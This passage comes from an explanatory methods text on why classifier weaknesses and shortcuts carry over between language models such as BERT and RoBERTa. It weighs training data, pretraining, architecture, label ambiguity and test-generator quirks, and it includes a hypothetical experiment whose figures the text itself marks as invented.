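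A cleaner test is to plant the shortcut in the training data. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some training cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. The fine-tuned model scored 65.8% on new cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a misleading one. A fairly modern language model can apparently pick up a bad habit from labelled data, although Llama may have been inclined to trust suggestions from the start. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because every version in it had trained with the mostly correct suggestions. Adding a version trained with suggestions that were right only 20% of the time, as often as chance, would help separate them.

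Gao and colleagues also tested which rule a model follows when two rules fit the training data equally well. Each training example had two numbers and an answer halfway between them, such as 8 and 12 with the answer 10. "Add two to the first number" and "subtract two from the second" both fit every example. On new pairs where the rules disagree, such as 17 and 5, the fine-tuned model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. The training answers can't explain that preference, so it must come from something else, such as pretraining or chance. If two classifiers share a shortcut that the data permit but don't require, the data are therefore only part of the explanation.

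All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' runs began from the same pretrained BERT, so the failure of every run on passives could come from either that model or MNLI. *The MultiBERTs* provides 25 BERT models that can help separate these explanations because they differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the pretraining text. A tester could fine-tune each model several times on MNLI. If scores vary much more between the 25 models than between runs of one model, chance in pretraining matters. If all 25 fail on passives, the particular pretrained model isn't the cause, although the pretraining text still might be.

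Changing the base model also requires many runs. Diender (2023), in *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, therefore compared 30 runs of RoBERTa with the 100 runs of BERT. RoBERTa has almost the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, so a consistent difference between the two is more likely to come from pretraining than from architecture.

Testers outside the companies that make commercial language models cannot vary the models' pretraining. At best, they can choose models that are unlikely to share pretraining, and the developers' names are only a rough guide to whether models do.

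**Architecture.** Yuan and colleagues changed one feature of a classifier at a time and measured how much less often texts transferred to the changed classifier than to a retrained copy of the original. They produced the texts with two editing methods, a greedy search and a genetic algorithm.

| What differs between the two classifiers | Greedy search: news / film | Genetic algorithm: news / film |
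|---|---|---|
| How they split text into units | 28.6 / 28.5 points | 3.0 / 4.9 points |
| Network type | 19.7 / 14.5 points | 1.8 / 2.1 points |
| Word representations | 8.5 / 11.4 points | 1.5 / 1.5 points |
| Number of layers | 6.6 / 4.5 points | 1.3 / 1.1 points |

Whether a classifier reads words, parts of words or single characters had the largest effect on how often weaknesses carried over in every case. That makes sense for edits that swap words, since a character-based classifier processes a rare synonym quite differently from a word-based one. It may matter less for a hypothesis about reversed expectations. The features rank in the same order for both editing methods, but the size of their effects differs. With the genetic algorithm, changing any of these features made less than five points' difference, so how someone writes the test items can matter more than the classifier's architecture.

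Architecture is a convincing explanation for a weakness when the design makes the right answer impossible. The older classifier, for example, ignores word order, so it can't tell whether the judge or the lawyer is the subject of a sentence. Architecture is a weaker explanation for BERT and its relatives, which can represent word order.

Adding more classifiers doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous items or wrong labels, so the tester has to change the items. If two classifiers share 60 failures and only 10 remain after people have removed the disputed items, most of the apparent transfer came from the labels. The tester also has to remove disputed items from the controls, because otherwise the controls would be more ambiguous than the test items.

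A language model that writes all the test items may give them a common quirk. GPT-4, for example, often put swimming pools in the contradictions it wrote. If the quirk confuses both classifiers, their shared failure will look like support for the hypothesis. Controls written by the same generator reveal this problem only if they have the quirk too. A second generator, preferably from another developer, is a better check, and a few dozen handwritten items are better still. The second generator should see only the failure hypothesis, because showing it the first generator's sentences would pass on their style.

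One experiment can test several causes. Suppose a tester fine-tunes BERT and RoBERTa on two versions of SST-2, one with 500 varied reversal sentences added and the other with 500 ordinary sentences added to keep the sizes equal. Training each combination five times gives 20 classifiers. Two generators then write test and control items from the plane hypothesis, and people check the labels. The invented figures below are the average gaps between the failure rates on test and control items.

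| Training data | BERT: generator A / B | RoBERTa: generator A / B |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and ordinary sentences | 70 / 62 points | 45 / 12 points |
| SST-2 and reversals | 15 / 12 points | 10 / 8 points |

BERT's gap is large with both generators and shrinks when the training data include reversals, so its weakness is real and largely due to missing data. RoBERTa's gap is large only with generator A, so most of its failures seem to depend on how that generator writes. A tester who used only generator A would have reported clear transfer from BERT to RoBERTa. The next step would be to find out what generator A's sentences have in common and write a new failure hypothesis about that.
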